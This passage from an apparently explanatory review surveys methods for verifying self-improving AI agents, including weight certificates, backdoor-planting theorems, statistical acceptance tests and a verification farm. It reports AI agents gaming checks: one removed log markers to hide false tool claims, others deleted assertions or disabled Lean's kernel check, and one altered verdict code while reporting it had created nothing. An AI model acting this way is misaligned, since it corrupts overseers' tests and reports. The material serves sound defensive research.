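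SEVerA's guarantee holds for every possible θ, while this one holds only for θ in *T*, but it can cover behaviour that no guard could enforce. It does not ensure that the network will learn anything new, because a region containing only the current weights satisfies the definition but allows no learning. Even a large region may leave no room to change the weights in the directions that matter for the next task. Finding the largest region exactly is intractable, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for simpler shapes, such as a box that gives each weight its own range. They report that their method matches or beats the usual ways of preventing forgetting in tests that include image classification and hate-speech detection.

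Their guarantee concerns an average over a data distribution, which they have to estimate from a finite sample, so it is partly statistical and holds only with high probability. It also allows some individual errors, unlike the requirement that *y* is always positive.

*SafeAdapt* (2026) uses the same method for agents that learn by trial and error. It starts from an agent that behaves safely in one environment, computes a region of weights that preserves that behavior, and keeps later training within the region. The certificate covers only the original environment, so the agent could still act unsafely in a new one.

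Such a region is an invariant for any number of updates, as long as the network's structure stays the same. If an AI agent designs a successor with more layers, the old region doesn't apply to it, and the agent would need a new certificate. Nobody yet knows how to compute a certificate of any property close to "safe" for a model that can design its own successor.

### Shorter proofs from understanding

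Verification tools treat the weights as arbitrary numbers. If people understood how a network works, they could write a shorter proof that follows its computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea on 151 tiny transformers trained to return the largest of a few numbers.

Suppose the network receives four numbers, each with 64 possible values. Checking all 64⁴ inputs (about 16.8 million) gives its exact accuracy. The network works roughly by putting most of its attention on the largest number and copying that number to the output. A verifier can therefore check how much more attention the larger number gets in each of the 64 × 64 pairs, and how well the network copies each of the 64 values. Combining these results gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy with far fewer calculations.

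The guarantee is weaker because the proof has to assume the worst wherever it ignores a detail. Gross and colleagues compared 102 versions of the proof. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding gave better bounds. The main obstacle was unexplained noise in the weights. Each piece of noise may be harmless, but without an explanation the proof must allow for all the pieces pushing the answer in the wrong direction at once. This problem gets worse in deeper networks.

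The same proof strategy worked on networks from different training runs, which is encouraging for successors. If a successor used the same mechanism, verifying it would require new calculations for its weights but not a new argument. In a 2024 follow-up, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that learn to combine permutations of five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

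Language models are much harder to understand because a single neuron may respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train stand-ins, which are networks that imitate one layer and whose parts have labels such as "pathogen" or "workplace". A proof about a stand-in applies to the model only if the two match. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes a failure in which replacing a few words with synonyms changed the strongest labels from a pathogen sense of "culture" to a workplace one. Someone who relied on the labels would have approved a request they should have refused.

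Ladner and Althoff then used network-verification tools to prove limits on how much individual layers of GPT-2 differ from their stand-ins over a range of inputs to each layer. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90%. But only two or three of its 20 strongest features for a sentence provably stayed among the strongest across the range. Some of this instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the mildest paraphrases.

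The proposed method for verifying the whole model treats each layer's range as a contract, so the range of outputs proved for one layer must fit inside the range of inputs assumed for the next. For the sixth layer, the input range the method can handle is still about five times too small. GPT-2 is also seven years old and tiny by current standards. Even a complete proof would show only that the labels match the calculation, and the labels might leave out whatever is dangerous.

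### A trainer who hides something

So far we have assumed that nobody is trying to make the network hard to verify. An AI agent that trains its own successor might try, and so might an outside company that trains a model for a customer. Either might plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that the trainer can trigger with a special input.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about how well a trainer can hide a backdoor in a model. The first applies to any classifier but assumes that the customer can only send it inputs and see the answers. The trainer adds a program that checks each input for a hidden digital signature and changes the answer if the signature is valid. Only the trainer has the signing key, so nobody else can feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor. The only cryptographic assumption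 is that secure digital signatures exist. But a customer who could inspect the model might notice the signature checker.

The second result holds even if the customer has all the weights and the training data. It covers one training method, random Fourier features, which generates random features and then learns a weight for each. The trainer draws the features from a slightly altered distribution and does the rest of the training honestly. Telling the altered features from honest ones would require solving the continuous learning with errors problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Anyone who knows the secret used to alter the distribution can then change the model's answer to almost any input by altering the input slightly. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, under a different assumption. They did not prove this for ordinary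 large language models.

A sound verifier remains sound despite these results. Suppose a verifier accepts a network only with a proof that small changes to the input never alter the answer. It must reject the backdoored network, because the claim is false for that network. But if it runs quickly, it must also reject almost every honest network of the same kind. Otherwise its verdicts would distinguish honest networks from backdoored ones, which is infeasible by the theorem. The verifier stays safe but becomes nearly useless for this kind of network, and the trainer would have to choose a kind with a more transparent structure.

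It is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, build on an older idea for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose the right answer is known to be a linear function *f*, with arithmetic modulo a large prime, and the model is correct for 99% of inputs. To find *f*(*x*), choose a random *r*, ask the model about *x* + *r* and about *r*, and subtract the answers:

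*f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) = *f*(*x*).

Each question on its own is completely random, so each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. The result is therefore right at least 98% of the time. Repeating the process and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who chose *x* to trigger the backdoor gains nothing, because the model never receives *x*.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results of this kind for tasks where the right answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a sum of a few simple waves. The defence relies on the structure of the task, not the model, so it works no matter who trained the model. But nobody knows of a comparable structure for tasks such as writing training code, where one cannot add a random number to the request and subtract it from the answer.

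### Proving how a model was trained

A customer could ask for evidence of where the weights came from instead of examining the finished weights. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the trainer publishes cryptographic fingerprints of the data and the model. The trainer then proves, without revealing the data or the weights, that running an agreed training procedure on that data produces those weights. The proof is the same kind of certificate used in the private payments, but it covers a far longer calculation.

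Generating proofs of training takes considerable computation. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) tested their system, Kaizen, on an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. Generating the proof took 15 minutes for each training step on 16 images. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Checking the result took 130 milliseconds, regardless of the number of steps. An earlier system, zkDL (2023), used a graphics processor to prove each step in under a second for a simpler network of similar size, with 64 examples per step. Newer systems may be faster, but both networks were thousands of times smaller than a modern language model.

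Proving a single run of a finished model is easier. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkGPT, which can prove a run of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds with a proof of about 101 kilobytes. Such a proof would show a customer that an answer came from the model they paid for. zkGPT does not yet cover training or the generation of long texts.

A proof of training can block some backdoors. The backdoor in random Fourier features works because the trainer chooses the random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that the customer could supply these numbers, or several parties could generate them together, and the trainer could then prove that it used them. But this helps only if the customer knows which training procedure and data to ask for, and customers who hire a trainer for its expertise usually leave those choices to the trainer.

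A proof of training, like the signed log that Hatta proposes, shows where the weights came from but not whether they are safe. If the data contains examples that teach a backdoor, honest training on it will produce a model with the backdoor, and the proof will still be valid.

### Proving one answer at a time

A model with unverified weights can still give answers that people can verify. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to prove to a fixed verifier that each answer is right. The verifier is a small program that is sound for every possible model, so it rarely accepts a wrong answer, even from a backdoored model.

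Their experiment used the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Asked about 252 and 198, the model might answer 18 and add the numbers 4 and −5. The verifier checks that 18 divides both 252 and 198, and that

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left side, and therefore 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. The verifier does not have to calculate the greatest common divisor itself.

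A small transformer trained on examples of accepted proofs answered almost every question correctly, but could prove only about 60% of its answers. When the training examples also included the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, it could prove 96%. The guarantee against wrong answers is the same in both cases. Better training only means that the verifier rejects fewer correct answers.

The guarantee does not prevent a hostile model from refusing to prove answers at a critical moment. Like Chlipala's email server, the model could also leak a secret through its choice among valid outputs, since −7 and 9 are as valid as 4 and −5.

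The approach also requires a verifier for each kind of question. Proof assistants can already verify programs that have a formal specification, but nobody has a verifier for whether advice is honest or a set of weights is safe.

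## Accepting a change only if it is an improvement: proofs and statistical tests

A successor can satisfy every contract and still be worse than the version it replaces, so an agent that rewrites itself many times also needs a rule for deciding which changes are improvements. The strictest rule is to accept a change only with a proof that it is worth making.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with four parts:

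- A policy chooses the machine's actions. Any ordinary learning algorithm will do.
- A utility function measures success, usually as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
- A set of axioms describes the hardware, the cost of each operation, the utility function, the machine's own initial code, and whatever people know about the environment.
- A proof searcher writes candidate programs and looks for proofs about them. It can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of logic, or recording part of the machine's memory, so it cannot produce an invalid proof.

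Before the machine runs a candidate program *c*, it must prove a target theorem:

utility of switching to *c* at time *t* > utility of leaving the software as it is at time *t*.

The time *t* lies slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. Once the machine switches, *c* may rewrite everything, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side covers whatever the machine would do if it kept searching. Suppose a machine earns 1 point an hour and has 1,000 hours left. Rewrite A would double its hourly earnings, for a total of 2,000 points, but delete the proof searcher. If the machine waits, after 100 hours it will find rewrite B, which triples its hourly earnings. Waiting is worth 100 + 900 × 3 = 2,800 points. The target theorem for A is therefore false, so a machine with true axioms cannot prove it and will not adopt A.

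Schmidhuber calls an accepted rewrite globally optimal, meaning that making it is better than waiting for any alternative the searcher would find later. Stronger axioms or a different searcher might still have led to a better program. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but the conclusion also requires them to be true. Consistent axioms can describe the environment wrongly, and the machine could then prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

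### Why nobody has built one that works

Some target theorems are easy to prove. If a rewrite takes a moment to carry out and makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast, it is clearly worthwhile for a machine that will run for years, and the machine can prove this without calculating the exact utility of making the rewrite or of not making it. Most changes to an AI agent are harder to prove worthwhile. A new prompt, for example, may help because of how a language model happens to respond to it, and nobody has axioms from which to derive that response.

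*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar diagnosis. The obstacle is getting an adequate model of a complex learning system and then a proof about it. Uncertainty alone does not rule out a proof, since the axioms can include probabilities. AI provers have made the proof easier to produce, but they cannot supply the model.

Schmidhuber's own search method is also impractical. It runs every possible proof-writing program, giving longer programs a smaller share of the time. This is slower than the best such program by only a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. With ten kinds of instruction, a program 20 instructions long gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time. If a rewrite keeps a proof searcher, Löb's theorem also makes it harder to prove that the rewrite is an improvement.

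### From proofs to benchmarks

According to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, 2026), practical systems have replaced the Gödel machine's guarantees with statistical approximations. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (*Darwin Godel Machine*, 2025), which keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it picks some as parents, has each modify its own code, and tests the modified agents on programming benchmarks. Those that still work join the archive, even if they score below the best agent so far, because modifying a weaker agent may eventually produce a much better one. The agents cannot modify the procedure that manages the archive and chooses parents.

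The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of coding problems in several languages.

The developers also found that one agent had gamed a check. They had asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, and they detected these claims using special markers in the agents' logs. The agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions not to. The false claims continued, but the check could no longer detect them.

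Later systems change what the agents can edit or how the system chooses among them:

- The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its descendants do, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains.
- Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it is working on a task.
- Hyperagents, the system that learned to skip certificate checks, can also edit its improvement procedure. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups it with the earlier Gödel Agent for this reason.
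- The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, in limited periods that keep the standard of success stable for a while.

### When a useless change scores higher

Many self-improving agents keep a change if it raises their score on a small test set. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) argues that this rule is a serious weakness. A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a useless change will often score higher by luck. An agent that applies the rule hundreds of times will accept many useless changes and some harmful ones.

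An ordinary statistical test does not solve the problem over a long run. Suppose a test wrongly accepts a useless change 5% of the time, and an agent proposes 100 useless changes. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

Testing is also difficult when the agent can look at the results as they come in, because the usual error rate no longer holds if it stops as soon as they look good. An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate however often the agent looks and whenever it stops.

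PACE is a test of this kind, based on betting. It runs the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores any problem that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with 1 unit of imaginary money. On each remaining problem it bets half its money that the new version got it right, so a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. PACE accepts the change if the money reaches 20. Eight straight wins are enough, because 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. With one loss, it takes ten wins.

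If the change is useless, wins and losses are equally likely, and the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1, so the money stays at 1 on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise somebody who stopped betting at 20 would average more than 1. This limits the error rate to 5%.

Because the stake is fixed, the money grows in the long run only if the new version wins more than about 63% of these problems. A version that wins 60% is better than the old one but may never pass, however many problems there are.

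ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that rewrote their own prompts for school mathematics, using 40 test problems and another 120 to audit the decisions. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a real improvement. PACE accepted only that change. Agents that kept any change that scored higher accepted about three per run, and 30% to 42% of those did not help in the audit. In another experiment, no large improvement was available. PACE accepted almost nothing, while agents that kept any higher-scoring change accepted 13 to 21 per run, and the accuracy of the smallest model fell by 4.9 percentage points.

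A conventional paired test with a fixed number of problems did nearly as well, so most of the benefit comes from using any proper test. PACE's main advantages were that it stopped early and its results depended less on the settings. In the first experiment, it used about 18% fewer evaluations than the simple rule.

The guarantee covers each change separately, so the 99.4% calculation could still apply to a long run. The guarantee also assumes that a useless change is equally likely to win or lose. If the agent keeps seeing results on the same 40 problems, it may propose a change that suits only those problems. ZayxShawn's theorem does not cover this effect, and the evidence that the effect is small comes from short experiments.

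### One error budget for a whole lifetime

A Statistical Gödel Machine limits the chance that it will ever accept a useless or harmful change. Its designer chooses a total error budget δ, and each attempt to get a change accepted uses up part of it. One possible allowance for attempt *t* is

6δ / (π²*t*²).

These allowances add up to δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The chance of at least one false acceptance is no more than the sum of the chances at each attempt, so it is at most δ, whether or not the attempts are independent.

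A smaller allowance requires more evidence. Suppose each test case gives both versions a score between 0 and 1, so that the difference lies between −1 and 1. With *n* cases and an allowance of α, a test based on Hoeffding's bound accepts the change if its average gain is more than

√(2 ln(1/α) / *n*).

For an average gain of 0.02, this means *n* must exceed 2 ln(1/α) / 0.02². But a change whose true gain is 0.02 will show a smaller gain in about half of all tests. The last column of the table therefore lists the number of cases that ensures at least a 90% chance of acceptance, calculated with a formula from Wu and colleagues.

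| Attempt | Allowance when δ = 5% | Cases if the measured gain is 0.02 | Cases for a 90% chance if the true gain is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 17,500 | 57,300 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 40,500 | 95,200 |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 63,500 | 129,100 |

The allowance falls by a factor of 10,000 between the first and hundredth attempts, but the number of cases in the third column rises by a factor of only 3.6. Small gains are a bigger problem, because halving the gain quadruples the number of cases. Hoeffding's bound is also conservative, and a test that uses more information about the results can need far fewer cases.

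The guarantee holds only if the agent finalizes each candidate before drawing its test cases. Failed attempts count too, and restarting the agent must not reset the count, just as rolling back an agent must not renew its budget. The agent must also not be able to change the evaluator, the test data or the record of past attempts. The Statistical Gödel Machine therefore has a part that it cannot change, whereas Schmidhuber's machine may rewrite all its software.

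If all this holds and the measure of success stays the same, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change is an improvement by that measure, but the agent may never improve.

### What the budget buys

Wu and colleagues first tested the method on a numerical calculation whose settings a program adjusted step by step. They had computed every result in advance, so they knew which changes helped. They ran 2,000 sequences of 40 proposals. When the program accepted changes after a quick screening, 76.5% of the sequences included at least one accepted change that did not help. With the error budget, no sequence did, and the final success rate was 77.7% instead of 75.8%. The method needed about nine times as many evaluations as the quick screening. However, a 5% test for each change, with no overall budget, also accepted no changes that did not help, and it needed slightly fewer evaluations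 than the method.

In a simulation with noisier results, the budget reduced the share of sequences with a false acceptance to between 0.15% and 0.20%, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for the separate 5% tests. But nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that made no difference, and it rejected more useful changes, so the final results were slightly worse. The budget is easier to justify when a single bad change could do serious harm.

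Wu and colleagues also used the method while training an image classifier. They continued the training with three different learning rates and picked the version that did best on development images. They then compared it with the old version on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool. Only the new version was right on 3,941 of them, and only the old one on 954, so the method accepted the change. In the next round, the best candidate scored 0.4 percentage points higher on the development images. On fresh draws, only the candidate was right 401 times and only the current version 405 times, so the method rejected the candidate. In a later check on other images, the candidate was better by 0.04 points, so rejecting it gave up almost no accuracy.

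This was a single run with two decisions, and an ordinary test at the 5% significance level would have led to the same decisions. Wu and colleagues no longer count their earlier results on CIFAR-10 (another image benchmark) and LunarLander (a simulated landing task) as certified improvements, because the bounds they had plotted did not justify accepting the changes.

A budget can also stop progress. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence from each attempt has a fixed limit, the expected number of accepted changes over an endless run is finite. This resembles Scrivens's result about classifiers. To keep improving, the agent needs stronger evidence over time, for example from larger tests.

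### When the agent changes its own test conditions

An agent that improves itself may also affect the data it learns from and the tasks it faces. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) presents SEA, an architecture for this situation. SEA keeps the underlying language model fixed but lets the agent change its harness and how often it uses each of several short strategy instructions.

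Before SEA accepts a change to the harness, it runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates an anytime-valid lower bound on the gain. It then subtracts an allowance for how far the change itself shifts the results. SEA also divides a total error budget among an unlimited number of changes. If the evidence is too weak, it keeps the old harness.

The statistical methods come from published theorems, but many of those theorems assume that the data do not depend on the agent. Sengupta says nobody has proved the combination safe when the data do depend on the agent. The rule also accepts a change if the lower bound is no lower than a small negative tolerance, so each change in a long series could make the agent slightly worse. Feng and colleagues studied this kind of decline, called bio-creep, in a 2021 paper on updates to medical prediction software.

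On 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SEA raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one strong model and from 29 to 34 with another. Each result comes from a single run. The runs omitted the statistical test for harness changes because it took too long, so they are no evidence that the test works.

A simpler check, testing a fix on recorded failures, did prove useful. In one search, about half of the edits that the models proposed could not be applied to the code. SEA rejected the obvious remedy, stripping out formatting marks that the models seemed to have copied by mistake, because it fixed none of the 34 recorded failures on which it was tested.

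### A good score can be about the wrong thing

A statistical test can show that a change improves the score, but not that the score measures what people want. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed the markers did get a higher score, so any of these tests could have accepted it with an error rate close to zero. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that scores used to accept updates can rise while correctness on outside tests falls.

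Even a sound benchmark covers only some of the conditions an agent will meet. The guarantee for the image classifier applies only to the pool of about 50,000 images from which Wu and colleagues drew their tests. Requiring a larger gain can extend such a result to deployment. For example, a proven gain of more than 0.01 on the test is enough if moving to deployment changes the gain by at most 0.01, but that limit has to be justified independently of the test.

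### Failures that survive later improvements

Conditions may also change after the agent passes. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), language models repeatedly edited programs that check permissions before acting. The starting program checked the user's permission for every request. One optimised version saved time by remembering the answer until the user's access token changed. That version was safe under the original rules and passed every test.

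The researchers then added delegated permission, where one user's access depends on a grant held by someone else. If that person loses the grant, the user's token stays the same, so the optimised program keeps acting without permission. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 became unsafe under new rules of this kind, while the starting program remained correct.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether self-improving systems would recover, using the archive and selection code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and a related system. In 22 of 48 runs, the system was still choosing the same unsafe program when the experiment ended after 100 rounds of editing. Each of those archives contained a correct program, but the unsafe one had a better score from before the rules changed. When the researchers reran the tests and updated the stored scores, the system chose a correct program in all 48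 runs. A separate set of tests still found three unsafe programs after 60 rounds, so the updated tests had gaps too.

Retesting the program in use removed every unsafe choice on the main tests. Retesting only the programs that the system was about to edit made no difference to safety, because an unsafe program could still be in use.

A failure can also persist when the rules stay the same. PACE, SEA and the Statistical Gödel Machine all keep the current version if a proposed change fails, which is sensible when the current version works. Zhang and colleagues looked at cases where the current program and both proposed replacements were unsafe. Keeping the current program left the system unsafe every time, whereas going back to the original program made it safe every time. Going back is only safe if the old program passes the current tests. If no program passes, the system should pause.

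The programs also recovered more often when the models edited the original program instead of the failed one, though how much more often depended on the model. In the main experiment, systems that fully tested each program, or went back to one that passed, ended with correct programs and still cut running costs by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of testing.

### Finding solutions faster or allowing new ones

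An agent may solve more tasks after an update because it has become better at finding solutions, or because it is now allowed to submit solutions that the old rules excluded. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives a framework for telling these apart. An agent's native reach is the set of tasks for which some solution would pass under its default permissions. Its closure frontier is the set for which some solution would pass under any permissions that the current rules could grant.

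Lu illustrates this with small programs that take eight true-or-false inputs. Seven gates combine the inputs in a tree, with four at the bottom, two in the middle and one at the top. Each gate is AND, OR or XOR (true if exactly one of its two inputs is true), and all of them start as AND. The agent must change gates to make the program's outputs match a given table. It can match 3 tables if it may change one bottom gate, 3⁴ = 81 if it may change all four bottom gates, and 3⁷ = 2,187 if it may change all seven gates.

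One version of the agent tries programs in a fixed order until the verifier accepts one. Another also uses feedback from the verifier, which returns an input on which the failed program was wrong. The agent then skips every later program that would fail on that input. With all seven gates available, the first version needed 1,094 verifier calls on average and the second needed 10.42. Both eventually matched all 2,187 tables. Over 36,864 paired runs, which also covered smaller programs and tighter permissions, feedback reduced the number of calls but never changed which tables the agent could match. Feedback saves less computation overall than the drop in calls suggests, because the agent must also work out which programs to skip.

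More search does not help if the agent is not allowed to make a change the task requires. Suppose the output should be true if the first four inputs are all true or the last four are all true, and the agent may change only the bottom gates. When the first four inputs are true and the last four are false, the program should output true. But every AND, OR or XOR gate gives false when both its inputs are false, so the second half of the tree gives false. The top gate is still AND, so the program outputs false. The task is easy if the agent may change the top gate to OR.

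Lu also proves a general version. If a successor's default permissions stay within what the old rules could grant, and the verifier accepts nothing new, the successor cannot solve any task outside the old frontier. People can therefore let an agent improve its search without widening what it may do, and require human approval only for changes to its permissions or verifier, though they cannot use a benchmark score to determine which kind of change has occurred.

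Better search also uses less of the error budget. Lu's verifier is exact, but if each call were a statistical test with the allowances above, an agent that succeeded on its tenth attempt would need about 40,500 cases in that test to confirm a measured gain of 0.02. If it succeeded on its 1,094th attempt, it would need about 87,400, because the earlier failed tests would have used up part of the budget. Wider permissions can have the opposite effect. Unlocking all seven gates gives the agent 27 times as many programs to search as unlocking only the bottom four, so it may solve fewer tasks with the same number of attempts.

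## Trusting the proof checker when AI agents write the proofs and the checker

Every proof-based guarantee so far assumes that the checker accepts only valid proofs of the right statement. This assumption is fairly safe when people write proofs to find out whether something is true, but less safe when training rewards an AI agent every time the checker accepts its work.

Suppose an agent in training attempts a hard theorem many times and is rewarded whenever the checker accepts its proof. One attempt in 1,000 produces a genuine proof, and two in 1,000 find a flaw that makes the checker accept a bad one. Two thirds of the rewards then go to attempts that used the flaw, so training makes the agent more likely to use it again. If the theorem is false, all the rewards go to such attempts. A flaw that no honest user would run into can become the easiest way to earn a reward. On the Lean community's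 forum, Rute (2025) listed AI-generated proofs among the adversarial situations in which people should be able to feel reasonably safe using a proof-checking tool.

### How a passing verdict can be empty

The specification may be too weak. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes a model rewarded for writing Dafny programs that passed the verifier. Some tasks came with a helper function that already computed the answer. The model could get the full reward by returning the helper's result, which met the specification without implementing the algorithm the researchers wanted.

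An agent that writes its own specification can make it trivial, with a postcondition that is always true or a precondition that no input satisfies. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for either, because a trivial specification that verifies could otherwise score higher than a serious one that doesn't. Such errors also occur by accident. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) presents tools that look for Lean benchmark problems whose statements are provably wrong or trivially true, and for pitfalls such as subtraction that stops at zero, as in `spend`.

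A proof may also rest on something nobody has proved. Verifiers usually let a programmer assume a statement temporarily, and if the assumption is false, every conclusion follows from it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) cites AlphaVerus, a system for producing verified Rust code, in which a model learned to pass the verifier by assuming a falsehood. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a large Lean project in which a person or agent relaxed the check on which axioms the main theorems may use. An audit caught the change 14 minutes later. Even a strict axiom check misses an assumption that the author has added to the theorem as a condition, so someone also has to read the theorem.

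Agents can interfere with tests too. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) cites models that overwrote unit tests, deleted assertions or stopped programs early to get a passing score.

Finally, the checker may not check the proof properly. *BenchShield* (2026) describes an agent that submitted Lean code with the kernel's check turned off. The benchmark rebuilt the project from scratch in isolation but still gave full marks, because the submission included the setting that turned off the check. In Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Lean appears to accept a nonsensical short proof of the theorem. The cause was a bug outside the kernel, in a function that extracts part of a text. The company found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

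### Checking an answer of "no solution"

Tobias Philipp, of the German security company secunet, built what he calls a verification farm to withstand all these failures. AI agents, nearly all running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the proofs and code. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs.

The farm checks the answers of solvers. When a solver reports that a formula has a solution, it can supply the solution for anyone to check, but when it reports that none exists, it has no solution to supply. Program verifiers depend on the second kind of answer. Verus, a verifier for Rust, uses the solver Z3 to look for any way the program could break its specification, and accepts the program if Z3 reports that there is none. If that report is wrong, Verus could accept a faulty program.

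Philipp's remedy is to require a certificate with every answer of "no solution". His example has two unknowns, *x* and *y*, each true or false, and four clauses:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

No choice of *x* and *y* satisfies all four. The certificate adds two lines, each with a list of the clauses that justify it:

5. *x* (from 1, 2)
6. contradiction (from 5, 3, 4)

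To check line 5, the checker assumes that *x* is false. Clause 1 then forces *y* to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so *x* must be true. For line 6, *x* is true by line 5, so clause 3 forces *y* to be true, which makes clause 4 false. The checker never searches, because the certificate lists the clauses in the order it uses them. Some of the certificates in Philipp's tests were 4.6 gigabytes, but a program that only follows such steps is small enough to verify.

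Even simple checkers can be wrong. Without clauses 2 and 4, the formula has a solution, since *y* can be true. Yet the agents found that an existing checker, lrat-check, accepted a certificate that this shorter formula has no solution. The certificate was in effect just the word "contradiction", with no justification.

### Frozen specifications and two checkers

For each certificate format, the farm works roughly like this:

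1. Agents write a specification in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They prove that if their checker accepts a certificate, the certificate's claim is true. Isabelle then generates a working program, the reference checker, from the definitions.
2. Reviewing agents search the specification for counterexamples, and a person checks that it says what it should. The farm then freezes it. An agent that finds a frozen specification unworkable can report the problem but may not edit the specification.
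3. Other agents write a faster checker in Rust and use Verus to verify it against a line-by-line copy of the specification.
4. A separate agent repeats all the builds and tests from a clean start, because the farm does not count an agent's evidence about its own work.

Each format has two separately written checkers, except the format for fixed-length binary numbers and floating-point arithmetic, which has only one.

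Each product also has a trust manifest, which records the trusted base by listing every unproved assumption, unverified parser and unchecked tool the product relies on, with a reason for each. A scanning tool compares the manifest with the code and raises an error if the code contains an assumption missing from the manifest.

Verus verified the fast checkers with help from Z3, one of the solvers Philipp set out not to trust. The agents therefore extended Z3 to produce certificates, and the farm checked every answer Z3 had given, including those used to verify the fast checkers. Relying on the fast checkers alone for those certificates would be circular, but checkers generated from Isabelle also accepted them, and the proofs of the Isabelle checkers do not depend on Verus or Z3.

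A certificate shows that a query has no solution, but not that Verus sent Z3 the right query. Another tool, also generated from Isabelle, therefore recalculates the last step of Verus's translation and compares the result with what Verus sent.

### What the farm found

The farm certified all 3,726 solver queries from 20 Rust packages, in about the time Verus took to verify them. However, 17 of the packages were small examples from Philipp's tutorial or from an agent's survey of Verus's features, and the other three were the farm's checkers. The result is weak evidence of how the farm would do on unfamiliar code.

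The agents also added certificates to clingo, which solves problems written as logical rules, such as finding an attack on a security protocol. Of the 15,693 runs that supported proofs, 15,662 produced proofs that both checkers accepted, and the other 31 produced no valid proof.

Along the way, Philipp found defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One checker, drat-trim, treated numbers with a leading zero as base eight, so it read −010 ("variable 10 is false") as −8 ("variable 8 is false"). It therefore accepted an invalid proof that "variable 8 is true" and "variable 10 is false" could not both hold.

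A solver called Sundance produced a valid proof about the wrong problem. It included conditions that the input had already withdrawn, and correctly proved that the enlarged problem had no solution. One of the farm's own checkers accepts this proof because the proof itself is valid. A checker therefore has to read the original problem and confirm that the proof is about it.

### Attacks on the farm's own rules

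Philipp then tested whether false results could get through the farm. He first asked AI agents to attack it, but their safety guardrails refused or stopped the work. Before that happened, one agent had altered the function that prints the verdict, while its final report said it had created nothing. He switched to a fixed list of planted defects:

| Planted defect | Attempts | Accepted at first |
|---|---|---|
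| False certificate | 5 | 0 |
| Error in the translation into solver queries | 39 | 0 |
| Edit to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden unproved assumption | 4 | 2 |
| Test that cannot fail | 7 | 7 |
| Change to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 |

The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary software around them leaked in six places:

- The protection for frozen specifications covered editing tools but not shell commands.
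- The scanner skipped some types of file, so it missed an assumption in one of them.
- The scanner read one line at a time, so it missed an assumption that ran over two lines.
- Nothing looked for tests that could not fail.
- The agents ran the check on the translation only because their instructions told them to, and nothing enforced it.
- The manifest named the functions that print the verdict but did not stop anyone from changing them.

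Philipp fixed all six leaks, and the farm then stopped every planted defect. He notes that this only shows the fixes work against the attacks he used to design them. A reviewer from outside the farm had already got past his first fix for the printing code with two new variants.

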